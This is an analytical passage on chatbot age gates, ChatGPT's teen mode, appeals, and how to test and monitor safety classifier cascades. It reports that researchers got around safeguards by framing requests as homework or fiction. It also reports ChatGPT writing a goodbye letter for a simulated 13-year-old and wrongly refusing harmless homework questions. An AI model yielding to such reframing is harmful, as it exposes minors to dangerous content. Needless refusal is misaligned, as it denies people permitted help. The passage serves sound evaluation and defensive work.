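A gate with one fixed cutoff can tolerate some miscalibration. Flores and colleagues explain that the score has to be right only at the cutoff, as long as people above it are riskier than the cutoff implies and people below it are less risky. Elkan recommends finding a suitable cutoff by experiment when a model ranks cases well but gives exaggerated probabilities. A service that uses several cutoffs, or doesn't know what share of its users are minors, needs good calibration across a wider range. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that calibrated scores let the operator easily adjust the cutoff when the costs or the base rate change.

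Calibration doesn't make a gate informative. If 10% of users are minors, a gate that gives every account a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell minors from adults. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) also notes that calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities. Suppose 1,000 accounts score 12%. Half belong to a group that includes many mature students, and only 2% of that half are minors, compared with 22% of the other half. The score is right on average, but a 10% cutoff puts all 1,000 under the strict rules, including 490 adults in the first group who would get the standard rules if the gate used their group's 2% rate.

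### Four ways to handle doubt

An invented service can show how the main designs differ. It has 10,000 accounts with adult birthdates, of which 1,000 belong to minors, and its gate gives calibrated scores:

| Probability of being under 18 | Accounts | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 70 | 6,930 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 80% | 600 | 480 | 120 |

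Let a misplaced adult cost 1 and a missed minor cost 9. Giving everyone the same rules, whether strict or standard, would cost 9,000.

#### A hard switch

The simplest design has one cutoff and two sets of rules. If the service applies the strict rules to accounts that score 50% or more, it misses 320 minors and puts 320 adults under the strict rules, at a cost of 3,200. With the 10% cutoff from the cost rule, it misses 120 minors and puts 1,120 adults under the strict rules. The cost falls to 2,200, although the number of mistakes almost doubles.

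A company that judged this gate by accuracy would choose the 50% cutoff, which classifies 93.6% of accounts correctly, compared with 87.6% for the 10% cutoff.

#### An age buffer

The legal age for buying alcohol in Britain is 18, but many shops ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25. This policy is called Challenge 25, and the imaginary shop in NIST's main test follows it. A service that uses face age estimation can add a similar buffer above its own age limit.

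Suppose the errors of an age estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. These are the shares of people whom the service would ask for ID:

| True age | Cutoff at an estimated age of 18 | Cutoff at an estimated age of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 31% | 89% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 11% |

The buffer catches nearly all the 17-year-olds, but most 20-year-olds have to show ID. That is tolerable in a shop, where the check takes a few seconds and adults can then buy their wine. Without a quick check afterward, a buffer is only a hard switch with a more cautious cutoff, and that cutoff can be too cautious. Lowering it from 10% to 3% on the invented service would catch 50 more minors but misplace 950 more adults, raising the weighted error total from 2,200 to 2,700.

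A buffer in years also doesn't correspond to a fixed probability that someone is a minor. Someone who looks 24 is more likely to be a minor on a gaming platform full of teenagers than in a wine shop. The same buffer protects some groups much better than others. In the NIST tests, one program estimated that 22% of 17-year-old West African girls were 25 or older, but made that error for none of the East European boys of the same age. A company that wants to follow the cost rule therefore has to convert estimated ages into probabilities for its own users.

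#### A third state

A hard switch treats every person as either an adult or a minor. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-based methods for likewise having no way to abstain when an automated decision would be risky. An age gate could have a third state for doubtful cases, in which the service asks for more evidence of age.

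Asking has a cost too. Call it C_ask, and suppose that everyone asked takes the check and that it is always right. Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than either of the other choices, which is the case when:

C_ask / C_minor < *q* < 1 − C_ask / C_adult

If asking a person counts as 0.3 units of harm, the service should ask everyone whose probability of being a minor is between 3.3% and 70%. On the invented service, that means asking 2,400 people, which adds up to 720 units. The remaining mistakes, 70 missed minors and 120 misplaced adults, add another 750. The total of 1,470 is a third less than the total under the best hard switch.

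The range shrinks as the burden of asking (C_ask) increases, and it disappears when C_ask reaches 0.9. Someone who thinks a face scan is about as bad as losing access to some content will therefore see no use for a third state.

Whether the service should ask also depends on how many people ignore the request. Leaving the 1,000 accounts that score 5% under the standard rules gives a loss of 450, because 50 of them belong to minors. Asking all of them gives a loss of 300. But if the service applies the strict rules to anyone who doesn't respond, each adult who ignores the request adds 1 to that loss. If more than about 16% of these adults ignore it, the service would do better not to ask.

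When OpenAI is unsure of a ChatGPT user's age, it applies the strict rules instead of a separate set for uncertain cases. An adult placed under them by mistake has to ask for an age check, so one who never notices the change or never completes the check stays under the strict rules.

#### A graded threshold

The gate could instead pass its probability to the downstream classifier, which would adjust its strictness gradually as that probability changes. The cost rule supports this because misclassification costs differ between kinds of content. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when these costs vary between cases, each case can have its own cutoff.

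Suppose the costs on the invented service come from two kinds of content:

| Content | Cost to a misplaced adult | Cost to a missed minor | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual role play | 0.4 | 8 | 4.8% |
| Violent fiction | 0.6 | 1 | 37.5% |

The penalties for errors still add up to 1 for an adult and 9 for a minor. With a hard switch at 10%, the service allows both role play and violent fiction to an account that scores 5%, and blocks both for one that scores 20%. With separate cutoffs, it blocks role play for the 5% account and allows violent fiction to the 20% account. The total penalty falls from 2,200 to 1,900.

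This improvement comes from information that a hard label discards. After a hard switch, the downstream classifier receives only "adult" or "under 18". On the invented service, the "under 18" label covers 2,000 accounts, of which 44% belong to minors. The downstream classifier has to treat an account with a 20% probability of belonging to a minor the same as one with an 80% probability, even for content where the difference should change the decision.

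The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is, rather than move in a straight line between the two sets of rules. Suppose a service blocks content that scores above 60 for adults and above 20 for minors, and lowers the threshold by 0.4 points for every percentage point of *q*, the probability that the user is a minor. It would block an item scoring 45 only if *q* exceeded 37.5%. But if wrongly showing that item to a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it from an adult, the service should block it once *q* exceeds 10%.

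Graded thresholds require good calibration over the whole range, and the company has to check that the downstream classifier works at every level of strictness. Users would have trouble understanding why ChatGPT accepted a request one day and refused it another. Parents could no longer get a clear answer about whether the teen protections are on. Some protections, such as safety alerts to parents, are also hard to apply by degrees. A reasonable compromise would be two or three published levels, with different cutoffs for different kinds of content.

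### What caution costs

OpenAI's classifier for photographs uploaded to GPT-4o's image generator illustrates this tradeoff. OpenAI tuned it cautiously, and in testing it recognised 97% of photorealistic children but only 77.6% of adults, so it missed about 33 of 1,113 children and failed to recognise about 206 of 919 adults. About 270 of the images it labelled as children didn't show a real child, and most of those showed real adults.

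This doesn't show that OpenAI considers a missed child six times as bad as a misclassified adult. The rule for weighing the two errors applies to doubtful images near the cutoff, and many of the 206 adults were probably far from it. The base rate also matters. If it were 1%, fewer than 5% of the people labelled as children would be children, so blocking edits based on that label would make sense only if missing a child were more than about 20 times as bad as blocking an adult's edit. At launch, OpenAI blocked both edits that undress someone and edits that change the colour of the sky, though many people would accept a 20-to-1 ratio for the first kind but not for the second.

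The other figures don't involve age. They compare the image system's own blocks with and without the extra layer of chat-model refusals:

| Prompts | Unsafe results | Acceptable requests refused | Increase in refusals ÷ decrease in unsafe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| From external red-teamers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% | 5.3 |
| From automated red-teaming | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% | about 12 |
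| Reflecting real use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% | about 1 |

If the rates in each row are shares of the same number of requests, the last column shows how many acceptable requests the extra layer refused for each unsafe result it prevented. On the external red-teamers' prompts, the layer was worthwhile only if an unsafe result was at least 5.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The last two ratios are rough because the changes in unsafe results were small.

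Caution caused the most wrongful refusals, relative to the unsafe results it prevented, on prompts that people or machines had designed to cause trouble. Acceptable requests in those tests probably looked a lot like forbidden ones, so a cautious model refused many of them. The two kinds were easier to tell apart in the real-use prompts, but a ratio of 1 may be too optimistic for ordinary traffic. If the wrongful refusal rate covers only acceptable requests, the unsafe result rate covers only forbidden ones, and 99 out of 100 requests are acceptable, then at that ratio the extra layer would wrongly refuse about 99 requests for each unsafe result it prevented.

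OpenAI's more recent reports don't allow this comparison, because neither the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 nor the one for Images 2.0 includes a rate of wrongful refusals. The Images 2.5 card gives a rate of 1.09% for unsafe pictures shown, down from 1.64% for the previous version on the same prompts, a difference that OpenAI found was not statistically significant. Without the refusal rates, outsiders can't tell whether the newer systems are better at distinguishing requests or whether some of the safety comes from refusing more.

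### An appeal is another classifier

An appeal uses new evidence, such as a selfie, to classify the person again as an adult or a minor. A mistake at this stage can keep an adult under the rules for minors or move a minor to the rules for adults.

#### Who appeals and who doesn't

In January 2026, OpenAI said that adults wrongly treated as minors would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access with a selfie. But OpenAI now says on its help page that the availability of age verification varies by account. Adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but others have to check whether their account has the option. For a while, the mobile app showed the option even to people who couldn't use it.

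The evidence Persona asks for also depends on the country, and may be a live selfie, an ID or, in Italy for example, both. An adult without a camera can use a valid ID that shows their full name, date of birth and photograph. An adult who looks young and has no such ID may have no way to prove their age.

Other adults don't appeal even though they could. Some object to handing over a face scan or an ID, and some miss the email. Others use ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheets and hardly notice the strict rules. Wrongly applying those rules to this last group does almost no harm, but a company can't tell from its appeal records whether someone is content or has given up.

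Minors can attempt the check too, and those who do are likely to be the ones who most want the standard rules. Seventeen-year-olds probably have the best chance of passing with a selfie, while younger teenagers may need help from an older sibling.

#### How appeals change the error rates

OpenAI has published no figures on appeals, so this example uses assumed ones. A service has 1,000 minors and 9,000 adults. Its gate classifies 12% of the minors as adults and 10% of the adults as minors. Of the misclassified adults, 60% appeal, and 90% of those pass the age check. Of the correctly classified minors, 20% try the check, and 10% of those pass.

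| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Missed minors | 120 (12%) | about 138 (13.8%) |
| Misplaced adults | 900 (10%) | 414 (4.6%) |
| Share of minors among people under the strict rules | 49% | 68% |

The appeal corrects 486 mistakes about adults and adds about 18 about minors. If missing a minor is nine times as bad as misplacing an adult, the new mistakes are as bad as misplacing about 158 adults, so the appeal is clearly worthwhile unless the checks themselves are very burdensome. Of the 414 adults who remain misplaced, 360 never appealed, and 54 appealed and failed.

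The cost rule can also show when the check is too easy to pass. In this example, about 3.5% of the people who pass are minors, well below the 10% cutoff, so the standard rules should apply to everyone who passes. If minors passed 31% of the time instead of 10%, they would make up 10% of the people who pass. At higher pass rates for minors, passing the check would no longer be enough evidence to lift the strict rules.

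Repeated attempts could bring a service closer to that point. A minor with a 10% chance of passing the age check on each of three independent attempts would have a 27% chance of passing at least once. Attempts with the same face are unlikely to be independent, but a teenager can change the lighting, use a different camera or have someone else take the check.

#### Mistakes that prediction no longer corrects

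Ending age prediction after verification protects adults from having to prove their age again, but a minor who wrongly passes keeps the standard rules.

The effect grows over time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the gate finds a quarter of the minors it is still missing each month. After six months, the share it has missed falls from 12% to about 2.1%. If 20% of the minors it catches appeal and 10% of those pass, another 2.0% of all minors get through. Nearly half of the missed minors would then have passed the appeal, and better prediction wouldn't find them.

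A company could keep running age prediction on verified accounts and ask for a second check only when the evidence that the recorded age is wrong is very strong. Roblox already rechecks users whose behaviour doesn't fit their recorded age. But some adults would have to prove their age twice, and those who verified to avoid being analysed would lose that option.

#### How appeals affect the cutoff

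An easy appeal reduces the harm of wrongly placing an adult under the strict rules, so it justifies a more cautious gate. With the assumed figures, 60% of misplaced adults take the check, which counts as a harm of 0.3. The 46% who stay misplaced, including some who took the check, bear the full harm of 1. The average harm is therefore 0.64 instead of 1. The strict rules also protect minors slightly less, because 2% of the minors the gate catches get out again. Together, these changes lower the cutoff for applying the strict rules from 10% to about 6.8%.

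That cutoff is right only if adults appeal at the assumed rate. A company that expects nearly all of them to take a quick selfie will set the cutoff too low if many refuse. Even when the assumed rate is right, the lower cutoff makes adults who can't appeal more likely to be mistaken for minors, and they have no way to correct the mistake.

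## How to test the whole cascade

Several outside teams have tested ChatGPT's teen protections on working accounts. Most of their results come from accounts that ChatGPT had already classified as teenagers', so they show little about what happens to teenagers it misclassifies. A company can measure how well it protects both groups by running the same requests under the teen rules and the adult rules.

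### What outside tests found

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026. After ChatGPT for Teens launched on August 18, the institute confirmed that its accounts had the new mode and reran the same prompts. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual role play, and it advised teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch than before. But when the institute's clinical reviewers thought a reply should include a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline only 23% of the time, down from 33%, Fowler reports. Referrals to a medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the institute considered warranted.

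The teen mode may not have caused the decline, because OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT for everyone in the same weeks. Running the same prompts on adult accounts before and after the launch would help separate the two explanations.

OpenAI disputes the findings. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's larger-scale data show ChatGPT displayed hotlines to under-18 users more often during the period. Both sides could be right if OpenAI counted total displays. That total could rise because more teenagers raised the subject, even while ChatGPT named a hotline in a smaller share of the conversations that needed one.

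#### Accounts with adult birthdates

Over a week, the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts that mentioned topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to the teen mode. OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals, not just what users say about their age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. A one-week test therefore can't show whether ChatGPT would have switched the accounts later or not at all.

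OpenAI also told Axios that users get some added protections during the wait, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. This seems to be a third set of rules, even though OpenAI says in its public description that it applies the strict rules when it isn't confident about a user's age. A full test would have to include this third set.

A more basic problem with using this test to judge the gate is that the testers were presumably adults posing as teenagers, so a gate that relied on their hours and habits may have classified them correctly. The test shows that telling ChatGPT "I'm 13" doesn't switch an account within a week, but it doesn't measure how often the gate misses real 13-year-olds.

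#### Alerts to parents

Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, in some cases for an hour, and no alert arrived. In its broader testing, the institute received four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a narrower count of two.

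OpenAI says that much of this testing happened before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Fowler replies that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests, and that alerts also failed well after that period. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that the institute's parent organisation receives funding from OpenAI. That funding would, if anything, give the institute a reason to judge OpenAI more leniently.

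The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a non-profit formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found similar problems in a November 2026 report, *Safety Not Found*. Its researchers set up four accounts posing as 13-year-olds, one each in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and linked each to a parent account. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the other two none. All three alerts were about suicide or self-harm, and none were about eating disorders or drugs. With only one account per country, the national differences could easily be chance.

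#### Harmful replies on teen accounts

The center also found that ChatGPT gave these accounts harmful replies to 41% of 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The researchers then tried to get around the safeguards on the remaining prompts, for example by presenting a request as homework or fiction, and the total rose to 82%. By these percentages, the workarounds succeeded on about 49 of the 71 prompts that ChatGPT had first handled safely. In one case, it wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

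The center counted a reply as harmful if it contained enabling information, even if it also included a warning or a crisis line. A narrower definition of harm would give lower figures.

The accounts had teenage birthdates, so ChatGPT's gate could not misclassify them. The 41% therefore estimates *s*, the leak rate under the strict rules, for prompts that researchers chose because they were dangerous. If *s* were 41% for some type of request, a gate that missed 12% of minors could add at most about 7 percentage points to the total leak rate, even if the standard rules let everything through. For such requests, OpenAI would do better to fix the strict rules first.

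A test of the whole cascade also needs to count wrongful refusals, which neither group's headline figures include. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) looked for both missed risks and wrongful refusals on an account set up for a child. They used seven kinds of risky request, plus harmless educational prompts on related subjects. ChatGPT gave few inappropriate answers, mostly about health and sexual content, but often refused harmless questions about anatomy homework, the history of slurs or how to avoid being hacked. Parents received no alerts about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware, and no notice of the wrongful refusals.

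### What OpenAI reports about its image generator

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) reports final outcomes, which are more useful for judging the whole system than separate scores for each filter. For each policy area, it gives the share of prompts that led to a safe picture, a blocked one, or an unsafe one that a user would have seen. OpenAI also ran the same prompts on the previous version and used McNemar's test to compare the results.

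This test uses only the prompts on which the two versions had different outcomes, because the others don't show which version is better. If neither version is better, each prompt with different outcomes is equally likely to favour either one. The test can detect a smaller improvement than a comparison of two unrelated sets of prompts could, provided that the versions tend to fail on the same prompts.

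Even so, failures are so rare that the test has little data. The share of sexual-content prompts that led to an unsafe picture fell from 2.07% to 0.52%. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, so the number of unsafe pictures fell from four to one. Even a fall from four to zero would have given a *p*-value of 12.5%, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. Meeting the usual 5% limit for significance takes at least six changes in one direction and none in the other. OpenAI found no significant change in unsafe pictures in any policy area, but it could hardly have found one in an area this small.

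The card doesn't break down its results by the gate's age label. OpenAI mentions extra evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors but publishes no results from them, so readers can't tell how often an unsafe picture gets through under the rules for minors, or how much of the overall 1.09% comes from a wrong age label. The paired design would suit that question well, since OpenAI could run each prompt under both sets of rules instead of on two versions of the generator.

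### Running each case under both labels

In a *forced-label test*, the tester sets the gate's verdict and then runs the downstream classifier. The test set should vary four things:

- the person's true age, with plenty of people close to 18
- the gate's verdict on that person
- the content: allowed to everyone, allowed only to adults, or forbidden to everyone
- the person's demographic group

The tester can choose the people and the content, but has to run the gate to find out its verdict. Two age categories, two verdicts, three kinds of content and six groups make 72 combinations. Content allowed only to adults should get the most test cases, because a wrong label is most likely to change the outcome there.

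The tester then runs every case under three labels: the true one, the gate's prediction, and the opposite of the true one. In an invented example, minors send 10,000 requests for content that the strict rules forbid, and the gate labels 12% of them as coming from adults.

| Label used | Leaks from caught minors (8,800 requests) | Leaks from missed minors (1,200 requests) | Total leak |
|---|---|---|---|
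| True label (under 18) | 88 (1%) | 36 (3%) | 1.2% |
| Gate's label | 88 (1%) | 480 (40%) | 5.7% |
| Opposite label (adult) | 1,760 (20%) | 480 (40%) | 22.4% |

When the downstream classifier is given the true label, any leak is its own error, and the leak rate here is 1.2%. With the gate's label, the rate rises to 5.7%, so the gate adds about 4.4 points. Testing with the opposite label shows the leak rate if the gate misjudged every minor.

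Testing with the opposite label also exposes correlated failure. Under the standard rules, 20% of caught minors' requests leak, compared with 40% of missed minors' requests. A company that tested the gate and the downstream classifier separately would know only that the gate misses 12% of minors and that the average leak rates are 1.2% and 22.4%. The leak formula would turn these averages into a total of 3.8%, a third less than the true figure.

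The same three runs work for adults if they count wrongful blocks instead of leaks. They would also show whether the strict rules block misplaced adults more often in one group than in another.

Subtracting the totals can hide errors that cancel out. A downstream classifier may occasionally stop a request under the standard rules but let the same request through under the strict ones, for instance because it applies a longer policy less accurately. The tester should therefore count the cases that the gate's label made worse separately from those it made better.

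Because there are only two labels, the gate's label always matches one of the two forced labels, so a company could skip a third of the runs by reusing results. It should still run a good sample of cases through the live system from start to finish, because a forced label always reaches the downstream classifier, while in the real product the gate's label might arrive late or fail to reach one of several filters. Chatbots also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester should repeat each run. Otherwise, small differences between the results for each label may just be chance.

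Outsiders can run a rough version of this test by sending the same prompts from two ChatGPT accounts, one registered with a 15-year-old's birthdate and one with a 40-year-old's. They would have to check which mode the adult account is in before and after each session, since age prediction can switch it. The comparison would measure how much the two sets of rules differ in practice, but not how many real teenagers the gate misses.

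### How many cases a test needs

The fewer mistakes a gate makes, the more test cases a tester needs to study them. The first Sora classifier missed 2.14% of minors, so a tester would need about 50 / 0.0214 = 2,340 minors to find 50 that it missed. Finding 50 missed minors in each of six demographic groups would take about 14,000. If the gate missed 12%, about 2,500 minors would be enough for all six groups.

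These numbers give 50 missed minors only on average. The tester needs about 2,900 minors in a group with the lower miss rate to be 95% sure of finding at least 50 misses. The Sora classifier missed only 34 children in OpenAI's test, which would be fewer than six per group.

Fifty cases also give only a rough estimate of *a*, the leak rate among missed minors. If 10 of the 50 requests leak, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. This uncertainty matters more when the gate misses more minors. With *s* at 1%, the total leak would be between 1.2% and 1.7% for a gate that misses 2.14% of minors, and between 2.2% and 4.8% for one that misses 12%.

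Comparing groups takes even more cases. Suppose *a* is 20% in one group and 40% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the tester needs about 80 missed minors in each group. At a miss rate of 2.14%, that means testing roughly 3,700 minors per group, or 22,000 for six groups.

#### Oversampling and reweighting

Running the gate usually costs much less than testing a chatbot's replies and having people grade them. A company can therefore run the gate on a large pool of people, then test the chatbot's replies to everyone the gate misjudged and to only a sample of the rest.

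Suppose the gate misses 214 of 10,000 minors, and the company tests one forbidden request from each of the 214 and from another 214 whom the gate caught. About 43 of the missed minors' requests leak (20%), and about 2 of the others (1%). Adding these up gives a leak rate of 10.5%, which is far too high because missed minors make up half of the sample but only 2.14% of the pool. The company has to weight each rate by its share of the real population:

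2.14% × 20% + 97.86% × 1% = 1.4%

Oversampling gives a much better estimate of *a*, but it can make the estimate of the total leak worse. Caught minors account for nearly 98% of the weight in that total, and the company has estimated their leak rate from only two leaks. A few thousand more requests from caught minors would improve the estimate of the total far more than additional requests from missed minors would.

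The weights should also reflect how often people ask for each type of content and how many users belong to each group, which only the company knows. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for its Images 2.5 test, so outsiders can't convert the 1.09% into a rate for real traffic.

#### When a test finds no failures

OpenAI reports that the new image generator showed no unsafe pictures for prompts about extremism, a rate of 0.00%. The percentages in that row are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. By the *rule of three*, if a test finds no failures in *n* independent cases, the true failure rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*.

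If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule estimates the largest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. That rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. For 39 prompts, the rule gives 7.7%, and the exact answer is 7.4%. The extremism result is therefore compatible with a failure rate several times the generator's average.

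| Cases with no failures | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same reasoning gives the minimum size of a test against a standard. The Youth AI Safety Institute requires chatbots to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, because a miss could be fatal. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot meets this standard, testers need 59 disclosures if it misses none, and more if it misses any.

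The rule also applies to the missing parental alerts. If 13 new accounts that should have triggered an alert produced none, the true alert rate for such accounts could still be about 20%. The result rules out a system that usually works on new accounts, but it doesn't show whether slow account linking caused the missing alerts.

These calculations hold only if the cases are independent. ChatGPT's gate classifies each account, so the sample size for testing it is the number of accounts used to send the institute's 1,000 teenage-sounding prompts. If the prompts came from ten accounts, the sample size is ten.

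### Appeals and labels over time

A gate can assign the right label too late. Suppose it misses a minor who makes two risky requests a day, and 20% of those requests leak. The minor will have seen about three leaks if the gate corrects the label after one week, and between five and six if it takes two weeks. A test that checks labels only at the end of the two weeks would count the minor as correctly classified in either case. Testers should record when each account gets each label and count the requests it makes under the wrong rules.

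Other parts of ChatGPT's cascade are slow too. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media found that alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to reach parents. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, OpenAI warns in its documentation that changes to parental controls may not take effect immediately and that some apply only to new conversations.

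To test label changes, a tester can begin a violent role play on an account with the standard rules, change the label to under 18, and continue the same conversation. Even if the strict rules now apply, ChatGPT's earlier replies are still in its context, so it may continue in the same style. The tester can compare the result with that of a new conversation on the same account.

Account history also needs to vary. The institute received alerts only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Testers using only new accounts would have concluded that alerts never work, while using only old ones would have hidden the failure of alerts when a teenager first mentions a crisis. Running the same prompts on accounts that are an hour, a day, two weeks and two months old would cover most of the delays OpenAI has described.

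To test appeals, the tester should follow a group of misplaced adults from the start, including those who never appeal. The tester should record how many notice the strict rules, how many have the option to verify their age, how many complete the check, how many pass, and how long it takes. The tester should then repeat a request that the strict rules had blocked, since passing the check helps only if the downstream classifier receives the new label. The results for each step should be broken down by demographic group, because small gaps between groups at each step can add up to a large one.

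Minors who pass the check are harder to study. A company shouldn't ask teenagers to practise deceiving it, but it can run photographs of minors, used with consent, through the selfie check. It can also ask adult testers to try borrowed photographs, disguises and repeated attempts.

### Retesting when a stage changes

Changing one stage can make earlier results for another stage out of date. Suppose an improved gate misses 6% of minors instead of 12%. If *s* stays at 1% and *a* at 20%, the total leak should fall from 3.3% to 2.1%. But the additional minors it catches are probably the easier ones, whose messages the downstream classifier also handles well. If only 5% of their requests had been leaking, the leak rate among the minors still missed is 35%, and the total leak falls only to 3.0%.

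The company should repeat the test after any change to the gate, its threshold, either set of rules, the downstream classifier or the appeal. Forced labels reduce the work. If the company has stored the results for every case under both labels, it can test a new gate by collecting only the new verdicts and combining them with the stored results. If the downstream classifier changes, the company has to run the cases again, preferably the same ones, so that it can compare the old and new versions with McNemar's test.

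Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, provide a striking example of a chain that behaves differently from its parts. Their chain detects *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. It begins with a list of text patterns, followed by a cheap classifier and then a small language model. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or pass it on. These are the F1 scores:

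| Prompts | Cheap classifier alone | Language model alone | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From sources used in training | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.911 |
| The same, with altered spelling and hidden characters | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| From new sources | 0.412 | 0.981 | 0.573 |

On familiar prompts, the chain did worse than either classifier alone. The drop came from adding the text patterns, which decided about 18% of these prompts before either classifier ran. A company that tested only the two classifiers would have expected the chain to do at least as well as the weaker one.

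On prompts from new sources, the first classifier cleared 72% of the attacks with such high confidence that they never reached the language model, which could have caught nearly all of them. The language model's score of 0.981 calls for some caution, because attacks made up 97% of these prompts and a model that blocked everything would have scored 0.985. The language model did distinguish between prompts to some extent, since its results imply that it cleared nearly 60 of the 100 harmless ones.

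#### Thresholds and escalation margins

The chain passes a prompt on when the classifier's score is within 0.15 of 0.5. It blocks prompts that score above 0.65 and allows those below 0.35. Majhi and colleagues warn that this *escalation margin* needs adjusting for a classifier whose best threshold is far from 0.5.

Suppose a classifier works best with a threshold of 0.2. On its own, it would block a prompt that scores 0.3. But the chain allows any prompt that scores below 0.35 without passing it to the second stage, so it allows this one. Adding a more careful second stage has made the system more lenient, although the classifier hasn't changed. To avoid this, the margin should be centred on the classifier's own threshold.

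Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the F1 score on new attacks from 0.478 to 0.573 but made almost no difference on familiar ones. A company that tuned the margin on familiar prompts would see almost no benefit from the wider setting and could reasonably choose the narrower one to save money.

Similarly, a test of successive age checks has to include teenagers whom the first check classifies as adults with high confidence, not only doubtful cases.

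### Monitoring without labels

Between tests, a company doesn't know the correct verdicts for its traffic. It can track its downstream classifier's block rate, but that is a poor warning of leaks. A harmful request that gets through counts as ordinary allowed traffic, so the block rate may stay the same while the leak rate rises.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proposes a way to estimate errors without new labels. A small statistical model, called a probe, reads the safety classifier's internal state and estimates the probability that its verdict is wrong. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because errors in the first are always leaks and errors in the second are always wrongful blocks. The deployer trains the probes on examples labelled according to its own policy. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes agreed with that policy better than a single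 probe for both verdicts.

The monitor then tracks each kind of verdict separately. It adds up evidence that low estimates of correctness have become more common than in normal traffic, and raises an alarm when the evidence passes a preset limit. Sandoval and Topcu tested it by gradually adding ten kinds of harmful content, absent from the probes' training, to traffic that Llama Guard 3 was checking. The monitor detected all ten kinds in each of 100 runs.

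After an alarm, the deployer labels some recent cases and retrains the probes. Retraining on a limited number of labels restored the earlier standard in 79 of the 100 runs. In the other 21, the deployer would have to retrain the safety classifier itself.

The probes can also reverse verdicts they flag as probably wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, they caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. The share of harmless items blocked fell by as much as 5.3 percentage points in some cases and rose by as much as 7.0 in others. Adding this correction changes the downstream classifier, so a company that does it should repeat the forced-label test.

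This method has limits that matter for age gates. The company needs access to the classifier's internal state, which it may not have if it rents the classifier from a supplier. Errors that don't change the probes' estimates can go unnoticed. The new harmful content also made up a median of 11.5% of traffic by the time the monitor raised its first alarm. In the earlier example with 1,000 minors and 9,000 adults, missed minors made up only about 1.5% of the accounts judged adult, so their number could double and still be far below that level.

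A cascade needs four separate streams, one for each combination of the gate's label and the downstream verdict. If the gate mistakes a minor for an adult, any resulting leak would appear among the requests that the downstream classifier allowed on accounts labeled adult. But that classifier can be right to allow such a request under the standard rules it received, so probes trained to check its verdicts against those rules wouldn't detect the gate's mistake. The company would also have to monitor the gate and occasionally check its labels against people's real ages.

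### Limits on testing with minors

In a forced-label test of the downstream classifier, the tester sets the label, so adults can write the prompts and read the replies without any child taking part. Ersoz and colleagues did this with simulated minors and a child account they controlled. They also published general patterns instead of the exact prompts that got past the safeguards.

The opposite-label run should always take place offline. Giving known teenagers the standard rules for a week and counting the leaks would deliberately expose them to the content that the strict rules are meant to block, even though the company could learn a great deal from it.

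Simulated children make the results less realistic. Ersoz and colleagues generated their starting prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't compare them with real children's messages. Real children may misspell words, repeat themselves, change the subject or plead with the chatbot. These differences can affect the downstream classifier and matter even more for a gate that predicts age from behaviour.

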